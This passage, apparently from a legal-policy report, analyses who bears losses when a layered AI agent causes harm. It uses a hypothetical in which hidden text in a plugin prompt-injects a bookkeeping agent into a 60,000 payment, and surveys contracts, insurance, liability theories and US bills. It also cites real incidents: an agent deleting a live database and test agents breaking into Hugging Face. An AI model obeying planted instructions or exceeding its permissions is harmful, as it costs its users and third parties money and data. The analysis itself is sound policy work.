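If P's new owner sells P commercially, the client can sue H's developer as the maker of the finished product, P's owner as the maker of the defective component, or both. Suppose a court finds that M was not defective and, under national law, assigns 80% of the loss to P's owner and 20% to H's developer. If H's developer pays the client 5,000, it can recover 4,000 from P's owner and bears the other 1,000.

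If P's owner is a small company protected by a waiver, H's developer can't recover the 4,000. The client can still sue P's owner, who must then pay 5,000 and can seek 1,000 from H's developer, so the client's choice of defendant determines who bears most of the loss. The directive has no exception for a supplier that caused the harm deliberately, but a waiver may be unenforceable under national contract law in that case.

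The client might prefer to claim from the bookkeeping firm under their contract. If the firm pays, and national law or a contract transfers the client's rights to it, the firm can bring the client's claim against H's developer or P's owner. It could recover the 5,000 this way, but not its own 60,000.

### If a volunteer gives the plugin away

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. "Open-source" here means that the code is public and anyone may use, change and redistribute it. Supplying software for a price is commercial, but supplying it at no charge can be too, as under the Cyber Resilience Act. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a business's website would qualify for the exemption.

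If the owner of P is a volunteer who meets these conditions, they aren't liable under the directive, so neither the client nor H's developer can use it to recover money from them. H's developer is still liable for the whole 5,000 because it built P into a commercial product.

| Situation | Whom the client can sue over P | H's developer bears | P's owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial owner, no waiver | H's developer or P's owner | 1,000 | 4,000 |
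| Small commercial owner with a waiver; the client sues H's developer | H's developer or P's owner | 5,000 | 0 |
| Small commercial owner with a waiver; the client sues P's owner | H's developer or P's owner | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Commercial owner who has disappeared | In practice, H's developer | 5,000 | 0 |
| Volunteer, with P in H's template | H's developer | 5,000 | 0 |
| Volunteer, with P added by the firm | Nobody | 0, unless H itself was defective | 0 |

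If the exemption also covered H's developer, a company could avoid liability by building its product from free parts, and the client would have nobody to claim from. The rule can seem hard on H's developer, which must pay for someone else's mistake, but the developer chose P and can inspect or replace it. Unlike a volunteer, who has no customers to charge, it can also spread the cost across its customers. If 2,000 businesses use H and two of them each cause a client a 5,000 loss every year, an annual charge of 5 per customer would cover both losses.

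The last row of the table shows the most serious gap for the client. If the firm added the volunteer's plugin itself, no manufacturer is liable for P, so the client must prove a defect in H or M, or claim from the firm. H's developer might also fall outside the directive if H were free software from a non-profit organisation.

The exemption protects volunteers only from liability without fault. If P's owner planted the hidden text, the client and H's developer could still sue under national law for deliberate harm, assuming they could find the owner.

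### What is left to national fault law

The bookkeeping firm must use national law to recover its 60,000, and the rules differ between countries. Outside a contract, German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, but it allows claims for deliberate harm and for breaches of certain protective laws. French law has no such general bar. In Germany, the firm could therefore sue an owner who planted the text, but its claim against an H developer who was only careless would usually depend on their contract. National fault law also governs most non-contractual claims against companies that use agents, because the directive covers companies that make or supply products.

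The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). It explained that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

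The proposal would have helped the firm only modestly. Its agent is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The presumption would have applied only if a court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The firm would still have had to show fault, and national law would have determined whether a purely financial loss counted.

The withdrawal remains controversial. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026 in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

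The revised Product Liability Directive already treats an AI product that injures someone much like any other product that does. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but gives an injured person no right to damages. The unresolved problem is how to compensate people and businesses for losses the directive doesn't cover, including financial losses and those caused by a careless deployer.

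Van Sparrentak also wants a liability law that covers testing and development. The intrusion into Hugging Face supports that demand, because OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke in. The directive covers only products that have reached the market or entered commercial use. Even if it covered testing, Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't claim under it.

Making deployers strictly liable could fill part of the gap. The client could then recover from the bookkeeping firm without proving that the firm was careless, even if no manufacturer was liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a rule would discourage the use of agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. The paper proposes a legal registry for AI agents as part of the solution, so this argument also supports its own proposal. But the concern is reasonable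 for a small firm that can't inspect M or P and might owe far more than it earns from using them.

For now, national courts are working out case by case how to divide liability between those who design AI and those who use it, according to LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?*

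## How far can contracts and insurance shift the loss?

To use harness H, the bookkeeping firm had to accept terms of service that may limit its claim to a small part of the 60,000 dollars it lost. H's developer had accepted similar terms from model M's provider. Insurance may cover some of what the firm can't recover, but since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding AI from one common kind of policy.

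### What suppliers promise

The table compares two model providers' terms with those of Anysphere, which makes the coding harness Cursor, and with the MIT licence, one of the most common open-source licences. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the cost of a third party's claim.

| Text and date | Promises about performance | Liability cap | Indemnity for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms (undated; as of 23 November 2026) | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims |
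| OpenAI, business agreement (1 May 2025; since replaced) | Works materially as documented | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Intellectual property claims |
| Anysphere, business agreement (undated; as of 23 October 2026) | Works substantially as documented; reasonable efforts to keep out malware | 12 months' payments, with the same exceptions | Intellectual property claims |
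| Anysphere, self-serve terms (13 August 2026) | None | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| MIT licence (undated; from the 1980s) | None | Excludes all liability | None |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. They exclude liability for consequential losses, including lost profits and data, and disclaim responsibility for features that third parties supply. OpenAI replaced its 2025 agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that the new version has the same cap as the old one.

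A customer accused of copying protected code can therefore call on its supplier for help, but a customer whose agent paid a thief can't.

Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* deals more directly with agents. A customer who turns on automatic code execution accepts all the risks, including outages and data loss. Customers must keep their own backups. PocketOS, whose Cursor agent deleted its live database, would have had little to claim under these terms. Anysphere also gives no warranty for optional plugins that customers install. The bookkeeping firm could argue that a similar clause in H's terms didn't cover P, because H's developer had supplied P in the template.

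OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, take the same approach to payments. Users are responsible for what agents do on their behalf, must set appropriate limits and must monitor their accounts. They use third-party plugins at their own risk.

Plugin authors accept duties too. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) forbid malware and require authors to report vulnerabilities promptly and indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims over their plugins. The terms also cap OpenAI's liability to authors at $100. P's new owner would have broken such terms by planting the hidden text, but the bookkeeping firm probably couldn't enforce them because the owner would have made those promises to OpenAI.

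### Treude's analysis of fourteen documents

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares fourteen policy documents covering nine coding assistants and agent tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently, classified their clauses, and found that providers typically give users the rights to a tool's output and make them responsible for its correctness, its legality and the consequences of using it. GitHub, for example, requires users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

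Replit and Cursor also required users to indemnify them against some losses. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater.

The count of nine tools slightly overstates the evidence, because the findings quote nothing from Amazon's document, a 2023 service-level agreement. The sample also mixes consumer and business terms, but the business terms in the table above follow the same pattern.

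Treude mainly criticizes these terms for treating whatever an agent does as the user's own act. That made sense when a tool suggested code and a person accepted or rejected it. But an agent may carry out many steps before anyone checks them, and checking gets harder as the agent does more.

There may also be no proof that the user did the checking the terms require. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied the documentation of four coding agents and found no record that would show whether the user had done so. Cursor's terms leave the evaluation of changes to the user, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates changes and records its own approval. Findings that something is missing need caution, because other readers retested eight such claims from the study and refuted five.

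### The suppliers' reasons and the customers' objections

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for self-serve customers state that the company would not offer its product without these limits. A harness developer doesn't know whether a customer will use an agent to tidy a calendar or pay invoices, and doesn't control the permissions the customer sets.

H's developer could cover occasional losses by charging every customer slightly more, but a bad update to a shared plugin could hit all the customers at once. If 2,000 businesses each paid 2,400 a year for H and each lost 60,000, they would lose 120 million in total, 25 times the developer's annual income from H. A cap protects the developer from a loss on that scale, but it leaves each isolated loss with the customer. The developer could offer more protection by setting a higher cap per customer and an overall limit for any one event.

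Customers object that they can't manage the risks they accept. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the position of a consumer in the EU. All six disclaimed assurances about quality, even for paying users, and made users solely responsible for outputs without telling them how the model works or giving them control over it. The customers' objection is weaker for permissions, which a business can set for itself, than for a plugin's hidden text, which the bookkeeping firm had no practical way to find.

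### What a contract can't do

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. The private client whose files the agent destroyed never accepted H's terms, so H's developer can't use its liability cap against the client's claim. The law also overrides some terms between the parties. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or deliberate injury. In the European Union, no contract can reduce what an injured person may claim under the Product Liability Directive. Suppliers therefore write their limits to apply only as far as the law permits.

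Businesses can still use contracts to settle which of them bears the loss after one has paid an outsider. Suppose H's developer pays the client 5,000 and tries to recover the money from M's provider. Terms like Anthropic's exclude consequential losses, so the provider could call the payment one and refuse to contribute. The exclusion applies even if the developer bases its claim on negligence or strict product liability. The EU directive also allows small software makers to have their customers waive recourse in advance.

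An indemnity can move the loss from a supplier back to its customer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims related to that application. If M's provider had the same clause and the client won a lawsuit against it, H's developer would have to reimburse the provider. The provider would bear the loss only if the developer couldn't pay or a court refused to enforce the clause.

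### What insurance covers when nobody broke in

The bookkeeping firm needs two kinds of insurance. *First-party* cover pays for its own losses, such as the 60,000, and *liability* cover pays what it owes to others, such as its clients.

Cyber policies often include both, but insurers designed them largely around attacks. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), insurers spent years defining a hack, and agents now raise new questions about that definition. If an agent deletes a database using a valid token, as happened at PocketOS, the deletion may not meet a definition that requires unauthorised access. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, and that cover would fit the PocketOS case better.

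The bookkeeping firm could argue that P's hidden text was an attack. The firm's insurer might reply that P's owner was entitled to update P and that the firm's own agent had ordered the payment with valid credentials. The firm's argument would be stronger if an intruder had altered P.

Technology errors-and-omissions policies can cover liability for software errors, according to the law firm Fenwick. Such a policy is the natural cover for H's developer, but it pays only what the developer legally owes. If a valid contract caps that liability at 2,400, the insurer won't pay more than that on the claim.

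General liability policies cover bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The standard American form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so such a policy probably wouldn't cover the misdirected payment or the deleted files, even without an AI exclusion.

These categories overlap. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that some privacy claims could fall under any of the three, and that cyber or property insurance might cover business lost when an AI platform fails.

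### AI exclusions and dedicated policies

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to policies for products and completed work and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third removes cover for all three kinds of harm. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any trained model that can create "content or responses" and so clearly includes M.

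Insurers are making a growing number of requests to state regulators for permission to use the AI exclusion forms, according to the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

These forms matter most for physical injury and defamation, so they would change little for the bookkeeping firm. Exclusions in errors-and-omissions policies are a greater danger to it, because those policies would normally cover clients' complaints about its work. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through both general liability and errors-and-omissions policies.

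Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. American courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal connection, so an insurer could rely on the exclusion even if the harm began with P, an ordinary program, and only passed through M. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

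A policy that doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily safer. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found no clear market standard and warned that such policies could lead to disputed claims.

Some companies sell or plan to sell insurance specifically for AI losses. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. The policy might not cover a prompt injection, since M could follow P's text while still performing as well as it did in its initial assessment. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that wants to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor raised $10 million in October. Even if it spent all of that on claims, it could cover only 166 losses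 of $60,000 each, so it would need other insurers to share the risk of one bad plugin affecting many customers.

### The 60,000 through a chain of contracts

Suppose H's terms cap all of its developer's liability, including for negligence, at twelve months' fees, which are 2,400 for the bookkeeping firm. M's provider excludes liability for consequential loss in its contract with H's developer, and P's licence offers no warranty. The firm proves that H's developer broke their contract, and the court treats the 60,000 loss as direct.

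H's developer then owes the firm 2,400 instead of 60,000. The cap also replaces whatever share of the loss a jury might have assigned to the developer in tort. The firm has no contract with M's provider because M came with H. H's developer has a contract with the provider, but the provider can call the 2,400 a consequential loss and refuse to reimburse it. The provider's own cap may not limit this claim much, since a harness developer might pay the provider millions a year. P's owner promised nothing. The firm could still sue the owner for deliberately planting the text, but the owner has disappeared.

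The firm is left with 57,600, or 96% of its loss. The table shows how other facts would change the result. In the third row, the firm has insurance that pays up to 50,000 for misdirected payments after the firm bears the first 5,000.

| Situation | H's developer pays | The firm's insurer pays | The firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's cap applies; no insurance | 2,400 | 0 | 57,600 |
| H also excludes consequential loss, and the court puts the payment in that category | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
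| H's cap applies; the firm is insured | 2,400 | 50,000 | 7,600 |
| H's cap has an exception for gross negligence, which the firm proves; no insurance | Up to 60,000 | 0 | Any share due to its own fault |

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's rights against whoever caused the loss. In the third row, the insurer can recover nothing from H's developer because the firm has already collected the full 2,400. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask, before setting a business's premium, which caps it has accepted.

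The cap applies to all the firm's claims together. If the firm also pays the private client 5,000 for the destroyed files, it can't recover any of that from H's developer, and its uninsured loss rises to 62,600. If the client sues H's developer instead and wins, the developer owes the full 5,000, which is more than twice what it owes the firm, its own customer, for a loss of 60,000.

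## How should responsibility be divided between the layers?

After the bad payment, everyone in the bookkeeping case can point to someone else, and each may have a good argument.

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s through a combination of software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early reports.

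Nissenbaum described three more obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies own their programs while disclaiming liability for them. California's AB 316 already stops defendants from blaming the computer. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that likewise argues that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. But companies can still blame one another. The European think tank interface lists the problem of many hands among the main difficulties with AI agents, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

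### Liability follows control

One solution is to make each party answer for what it can change. Reed and colleagues use a version of this rule, requiring a responsible party to have both knowledge and control. interface points to the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The main argument for the rule is that the party that pays for an accident is also able to prevent the next one. In the bookkeeping case, P's owner would answer for the hidden text, H's developer for the missing approval step, and the firm for the permissions it set.

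Dividing responsibility by control is difficult because control overlaps. Under the British law, the choice is mainly between the person in the car and the company behind the driving system. But several parties could have stopped the agent's payment, and neither a rule based on control nor the "but for" test determines each party's share of responsibility.

Singapore combines this approach with a primary role for the deployer. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for it and should agree with its suppliers on who does what. The framework also advises organisations to limit the agent's access to tools and data, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent, and tell its users what they are responsible for.

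This is good advice for preventing a loss. A firm that followed it would have required approval for a payment of 60,000. It is less helpful after a loss, because it creates no liability and a small firm can rarely negotiate terms with a model provider.

### The deployer answers first

Burgess makes the strongest case for starting with the deployer. Burgess's *Downstream Principle* holds that whoever accepts an output is responsible for it. Under this rule, the agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it, including for cleaning up harm to outsiders. Burgess adds that a customer can protect itself against an unreliable supplier by arranging a second one, while a supplier can promise only its best efforts.

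A more practical argument is that the private client shouldn't have to find the owner of a plugin before getting 5,000 back.

But the rule is fair to the firm only if the firm can then recover from its suppliers. If H's terms cap its developer's liability at 2,400, the firm that answers first may also be the only one that pays. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer can't excuse itself by calling its agent unpredictable, because published incidents have already shown that agents sometimes take irreversible actions without permission. The legal test is generally whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. This answers the excuse well, but it applies equally to H's developer and M's provider, so it gives no reason to start with the deployer.

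Srinivasan (2026) lists an alternative for legislators to consider, which is to presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. If this presumption were extended to a single agent with plugins, H's developer, which knows more about the system than the firm does, would face the first claim.

### Strict liability for the model developer

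The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Strict liability gives developers a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no court would think to demand. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes, so the argument is weaker for smaller losses, such as those from a misdirected invoice.

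An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says developers can spread the cost of safety across their customers through prices. The law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share.

Ramakrishnan objects in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability can make developers less willing to investigate new risks and disclose them, although society relies on them to do both. This objection seems stronger against negligence than against strict liability. Under negligence, a memo showing that M's provider knew about a weakness helps to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the provider pays whether or not it knew, so it gains less from remaining ignorant, though disclosure could still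 help victims prove that the model caused their losses. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking how developers investigate and reduce risks.

The more serious problem in the bookkeeping case is that M's provider didn't set the payment limit. If that provider had to pay for everything, H's developer and the firm would have less reason to be careful. Strict liability also works poorly for open models, because a developer that gives a model away has no customers to charge for the risk.

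### Liability only for carelessness

The case for negligence is that a careful company shouldn't pay for somebody else's failure. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on makers of AI they consider socially useful. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch also wants to keep most existing law, finding in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI largely fits traditional rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises the article as a call for "targeted refinements". Herbosch sees new problems only in complex systems and in systems that also benefit third parties. An agent assembled from several companies' software may well be a complex system, so his confidence in existing law may not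 extend to the bookkeeping case.

The main objection to negligence is that the victim bears the whole loss when nobody was careless or when carelessness can't be proved. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025), an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that courts have few agreed standards for judging a developer's care. Haykel suggests shifting the burden of proof. If the victim showed that the harm resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would have to prove that it complied or had reasonable safeguards.

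Rules about the victim's own fault can make negligence still harsher. Haykel counts 33 states where a victim who bears too much of the fault recovers nothing. The bar applies at 50% in ten of them and at 51% in the other 23. If a jury assigned 49% of the fault to the bookkeeping firm, the firm could recover 30,600 of its 60,000. At 51%, it would recover nothing in any of these states. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to argue that the customer was mostly to blame.

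### A fund that pays without fault

A no-fault fund compensates the victim without deciding who was careless. It only has to confirm that a loss occurred and belongs to a category it covers. Haykel cites the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion of the industry's money since the 1980s. Haykel suggests starting with a small trial in an area such as finance, where the fund could cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. The bookkeeping firm's payment might qualify.

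Little data is available for setting the contributions. In the earlier negligence example, the 2,000 businesses using H's template had a combined expected loss of 120,000 a year, so each would contribute 60 a year. But if one bad update to P hit all of them, the fund would owe as much as it collects in a thousand years. It would need outside insurance or a limit on what it pays per event.

If membership is voluntary, a common contribution may also lead developers of safe harnesses to leave the fund. Suppose customers of a safe harness cost the fund 20 each and customers of a risky one cost it 100 each. A common contribution of 60 gives the safe developer a reason to leave, and the contribution would then rise to 100. Compulsory membership would prevent this, but developers might still neglect safety because the fund pays for the consequences.

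A fund that can reclaim its money reduces that danger. The US oil spill fund pays when those responsible cannot or will not, then tries to recover the cost from them. A similar fund could pay the bookkeeping firm at once and look for P's owner later.

The five rules would treat the two losses in the bookkeeping case differently:

| Rule | The firm's 60,000 | The private client's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
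| Liability follows control | P's owner, H's developer and the firm share it, in unclear proportions | The same parties share it |
| Deployer answers first | The firm bears it unless it can recover from a supplier | The firm pays, then seeks recourse |
| Model developer strictly liable | M's provider pays | M's provider pays |
| Liability for carelessness | Whoever was careless pays; otherwise the firm bears it | Whoever was careless pays; otherwise the client bears it |
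| No-fault fund | The fund pays if it covers businesses | The fund pays |

Haykel also discusses giving developers immunity in exchange for audits or openness. Under the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, a developer that published its product's limits and known failures would be immune from claims over errors when licensed professionals used the product, and the professionals would be liable instead. Haykel objects that disclosure practices aren't mature enough to give professionals the information they need. A narrower immunity could cover only claims by the developer's customers. The bookkeeping firm would then lose its claim against H's developer, but the private client would keep theirs.

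### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Another way to choose is for the law to place a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, as the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Haykel concludes that this is often the developer, who controls the system's design, training data and safety procedures. But in a layered agent, different companies control these things. M's provider controls the training and H's developer controls the payment rules, so "the developer" doesn't identify which of them should pay.

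Suppose the expected loss is 1,200 per customer a year and either of two measures would prevent all of it. A confirmation step in H would cost 200 per customer a year, mostly in employees' time. Retraining M would cost 5 million, and its effect would last a year.

| Customers | Expected loss | Cost of confirmation in H | Cost of retraining M | Cheapest cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 5 million | H's developer |
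| 25,000 | 30 million | 5 million | 5 million | Either |
| 100,000 | 120 million | 20 million | 5 million | M's provider |

Retraining costs 5,000 per customer if there are 1,000 customers and 50 if there are 100,000. In general, with $n$ customers, retraining is cheaper when

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{n} < 200,$$

which means more than 25,000 customers. If the retraining lasted two years, the threshold would fall to 12,500.

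Making the wrong party pay for losses can be expensive. With 1,000 customers, a provider of M that had to pay wouldn't spend 5 million on retraining M to avoid losses of 1.2 million. It would compensate the victims, even though H's developer could have prevented the losses by adding a confirmation step for 200,000. The provider could instead pay H's developer to add the step. Any price between 200 and 1,200 per customer would leave both better off, if they could agree on one. With 100,000 customers, making H's developer pay could lead it to spend 20 million on preventing losses that M's provider could prevent for 5 million.

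A court that looks at one harness at a time may also misjudge which fix is cheaper overall. Suppose 100 harnesses use M, and each has 1,000 customers. In a case about H, the court considers only H's 1,000 customers and concludes that adding a confirmation step was cheaper than retraining M. Courts in the other 99 cases reach the same conclusion. Together the harness developers spend 20 million, although retraining M once would have protected all 100,000 customers for 5 million.

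Real precautions don't work perfectly, so sometimes both are worth having. If retraining prevented 75% of the loss, customers would still lose an average of 300 a year each. A confirmation step that prevented the rest would be worth its cost of 200. But a rule that made only M's provider pay would give H's developer no reason to add the step. If retraining prevented 90%, the remaining loss would be 120, so the step would cost more than it saved.

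A court is unlikely to know any of these figures. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that the court instead ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the answer. That party would pay for the accidents and decide for itself which precautions were worthwhile.

By that test, H's developer is a good first choice when a plugin comes with its template. It chose M, P and the default payment rules, and it knows how many customers it has and what a confirmation step would cost. The bookkeeping firm knows much less. But H's developer would need a real right of recourse against M's provider, because otherwise the provider would have no financial reason to retrain M, even when that was the cheaper fix. H's developer is a weaker choice if the firm added P itself or switched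 off H's confirmation step.

### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest to dividing responsibility between layers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would count as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent.

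This reverses the deployer-first rule. If the private client sued the bookkeeping firm under the Act, the firm could ask the court to leave the claim to H's developer. The Act would also void contract terms between developers and deployers that "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from an AI system. If the firm's loss qualified as harm, a court might set aside H's liability cap of 2,400.

But the Act recognises only two roles. H's developer and M's provider might both count as developers, and the Act would then leave open how to divide the loss between them. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks bills. The Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June (PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*).

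Congress took up liability again after the Hugging Face intrusion. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that technology companies should be liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. By the next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Making both liable would give Hugging Face a choice of defendants, but wouldn't determine how an operator and a developer should share the cost.

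A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. The act would help someone like the private client more than it would help H's developer in a dispute with M's provider.

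Two other drafts mainly concern the most powerful models. In September, senators were discussing a proposal to give AI developers a duty of care and let the commerce secretary request proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The government could also block unsafe models, and the draft would override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

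The other draft is a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

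Neither draft is designed to divide a loss like the bookkeeping firm's. The override could still affect the firm, because its claims depend on state law. The effect would depend largely on whether the final wording displaces only special rules for AI, such as AB 316, or also ordinary negligence and product claims.

### Guidance, identifiers and logs

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. The practices include limiting what agents can access, keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government.

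The guidance covers *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules, such as unauthorised financial transactions. But under the guidance, an agent that follows a prompt injection has been instructed by the attacker, so an injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The bookkeeping firm's 60,000 payment would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while the intrusion into Hugging Face would fit it well. The definition is useful for studying how laboratories lose control of agents, but it excludes a common way for a plugin to cause harm.

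Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly fair. The agencies recommend working with affected parties and setting up a channel for their reports, but the organisation whose agent caused the harm decides whether to do so, and victims can't require it to.

NIST lists clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work in a November 2026 report (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)). The report covers a workshop on managing AI incidents that NIST held in May, with more than 400 participants.

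Srinivasan wants agents to log every handoff of work to another agent, and to carry an identifier that connects each agent to its developer. Both are necessary, because even a perfect log of what an agent did is little help if nobody knows whose agent it was. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing identity systems can establish that an agent was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their proposed registry would link each agent to an identified person or company.

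In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model in which an agent's provider invests too little in safety when others bear part of the harm. To encourage more investment, they propose requiring platforms to admit agents certified as secure, auditable and authorised by the user, while letting platforms refuse others. A bank could then turn away an agent that kept no usable record. The model's simulations are illustrative, so they don't show how well this would work in practice.

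| Proposal | Status | Would it settle a dispute between layers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | In committee in June 2026 | Partly: developer against deployer, but not one developer against another |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | No: it makes operators and developers liable for hacking without dividing the cost |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | No: it helps outsiders sue developers |
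| Senate duty of care | Under discussion in September 2026 | No, but it could help show what reasonable care requires |
| Anthropic's bill | Under revision in October 2026 | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's guidance | Published, voluntary | No: it makes an incident easier to trace |
| Identifiers and logging duties | Proposed by researchers | No: they make an action easier to trace |

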